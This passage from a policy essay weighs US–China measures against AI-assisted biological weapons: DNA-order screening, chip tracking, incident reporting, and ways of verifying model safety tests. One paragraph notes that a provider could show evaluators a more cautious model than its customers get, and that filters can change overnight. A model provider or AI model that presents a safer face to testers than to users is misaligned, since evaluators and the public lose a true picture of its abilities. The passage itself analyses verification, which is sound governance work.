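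A government would usually break an agreement to report incidents by staying silent, which would be hard to notice. It could hide an incident or fail to recognise one, and the other government would learn of it only from a leak, a company's report or an attack. 玉渊谭天 wanted rules on what to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to do so. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

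Exchanging warnings would be most useful against people who still need a hosted service or have to buy materials, because nobody else sees what a person asks a downloaded model.

### DNA orders

Suppliers of synthetic DNA leave more evidence. Under a common screening rule, the United States and China would require every supplier to check for the same kinds of sequences, verify customers and keep records. They could also adopt the Australia Group's practice of telling each other about refusals, so that a buyer refused in one country could not simply order from the other.

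Each government could check the other's suppliers by placing test orders for harmless material that should trigger an alarm. If a supplier misses a share *m* of such orders, the chance of catching at least one miss in *n* orders is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With ten orders, that chance is about 89% for a supplier that misses one in five, but only 40% for a supplier that misses one in twenty. The tests would have to continue for years, and both governments would have to promise not to prosecute the testers.

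Together the two countries have about 58% of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA. That is roughly the coverage at which gains start to become large in IFP's model, so an agreement between just these two could be worthwhile. Biologists would face some delays and identity checks, but nobody would have to restrict an AI model. Neither government would have to reveal much about its technology, so this is probably the easiest of the five proposals to agree on and to check.

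### Large-scale computing

Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, so some researchers think tracking chips is the best way to verify an AI agreement. States would promise to report training runs above a certain size and to let others confirm where their large collections of chips are. Inspectors could check a government's declarations against chip sales, electricity use and satellite images.

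The method works for the largest general models but not for small biological ones. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, finishing training in 30 days would take roughly the following numbers of chips.

| Training run | Operations | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model at California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 96,000 |
| A model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
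| The largest ESM3 protein model | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| The downloadable ESM3 model | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 6 |

A site with 96,000 chips would draw more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a satellite or a power company, but six chips fit in one machine. A reporting threshold low enough to cover the small protein model would also cover a great many university laboratories. It would greatly hinder open research and would be unlikely to catch anyone who cheated deliberately. Inspectors would also miss someone who took a published model and trained it a little further.

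The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, so few countries would need to agree. The obstacle is political, because China would have to tell the United States how many advanced chips it has, including any that reached it despite American export controls. The United States tightened those controls again three days before the Shenzhen summit. Chinese officials would reasonably suspect that a register of chips would help the United States find and close more gaps in the controls.

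### Is a formal agreement out of reach?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis sees four obstacles to an agreement on AI limits: the main powers do not see the same threat, they are unwilling to accept limits, too many parties would have to take part, and the technology has too many legitimate uses.

Events since the summer support much of this. Bessent told CNBC that American companies should keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Chinese foreign ministry accused American companies that want to slow AI down of "fear-mongering". On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. In Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*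 (2026). A general AI treaty looks out of reach while he is president, and probably for some time afterwards.

Lewis's objections are weaker against a promise about biology alone. The United States and China disagree far more about who should lead in AI than about whether terrorists should get expert help with biological weapons. A contagious pathogen made by a terrorist could kill people in both countries, and neither government gains by giving terrorists better advice. Both countries belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons. In its 2025 safety framework, China warned about extremists who use AI to learn how to make weapons, and the White House has just tightened its rules on synthetic DNA, partly because it fears misuse.

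Only a few parties would have to join at first. Dual use is also a smaller obstacle if the rule covers a narrow area of knowledge and doesn't restrict programming, medicine or most of biology.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments may be unwilling to agree, but they can sometimes act in parallel without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered within days with similar cuts. In the same way, the United States could require a biological test before publication and invite China to match it. Each side could later withdraw its rule if the other did nothing. Chow reports that former American officials see another incentive in the talks themselves, which give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses. Kyle Chan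 of the Brookings Institution expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox and donated huge amounts of vaccine, while the United States contributed money and experts. In the same years, Soviet scientists were turning smallpox into a weapon. Cooperation against the disease saved millions of lives, but it was not evidence that the Soviet government was keeping its other promises.

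A rule against publishing the weights of models with certain abilities could still work if a country secretly built such a model for its military, because the rule would cover only release to the public. Inspectors would not have to search for hidden laboratories or prove what a scientist intended. Other treaties and intelligence services would have to deal with the danger from the secret model.

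### Checking without spreading the knowledge

To test whether a model can help with a weapon, testers have to ask it dangerous questions and know the right answers. Their questions show which problems they think matter, and the model's best answers may be useful to an attacker. If they retrain the model to bring out its abilities, they create a more dangerous version and a record of how they did it. A government that gave all this to a rival as proof would spread the knowledge the agreement was meant to contain.

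Each government could keep its test questions secret and share only the scores and a general description of its method. Governments could test models on harmless tasks that require the same skills as weapons work, as researchers already do in laboratory trials. But a developer whose model failed a secret test could not check whether it was marked fairly, and a government could fail a foreign model to protect its own companies.

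Chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with a similar suspicion of bias. The OPCW sends samples from an investigation to at least two approved laboratories, usually in different countries, and regularly tests those laboratories on samples whose contents it knows. An AI agreement could send each disputed model to two institutes, after first testing the institutes on models with known abilities. If the institutes agreed, their findings would be much harder to dismiss as biased, even if neither revealed its test questions.

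A hash could also confirm that a developer publishes the same model it submitted. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if even one of the model's weights changes. The developer could give both governments the hash when testing begins, and anyone could compare it with the hash of the published file. A match would prove that the file was the same, but not that the tests had been good enough, because researchers might later find a better way to draw out dangerous abilities from a model that had passed fairly.

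A hosted model offers no such assurance, because the provider can change the model or its filters overnight and outsiders can examine only what the provider lets them see. The provider could give testers a more cautious version than the one its customers use. Testers could buy access through ordinary accounts without announcing it, but they would learn about the filters and little about the model behind them.

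An agreement that covered only published models would place most of the restrictions and scrutiny on China. China's leading developers publish their weights, so American testers can already examine their models without permission. Most of the leading American models are hosted, so Chinese testers can't do the same. China would have good reason to ask in return for biological safety standards for American hosted models, for example, and supervised access for a jointly chosen team to test them. American companies would resist, since they accuse Chinese developers of using the models' answers to copy them. A small, supervised test would give a copier very little compared with the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's complaints, but someone in the US government would have to be willing to argue this.
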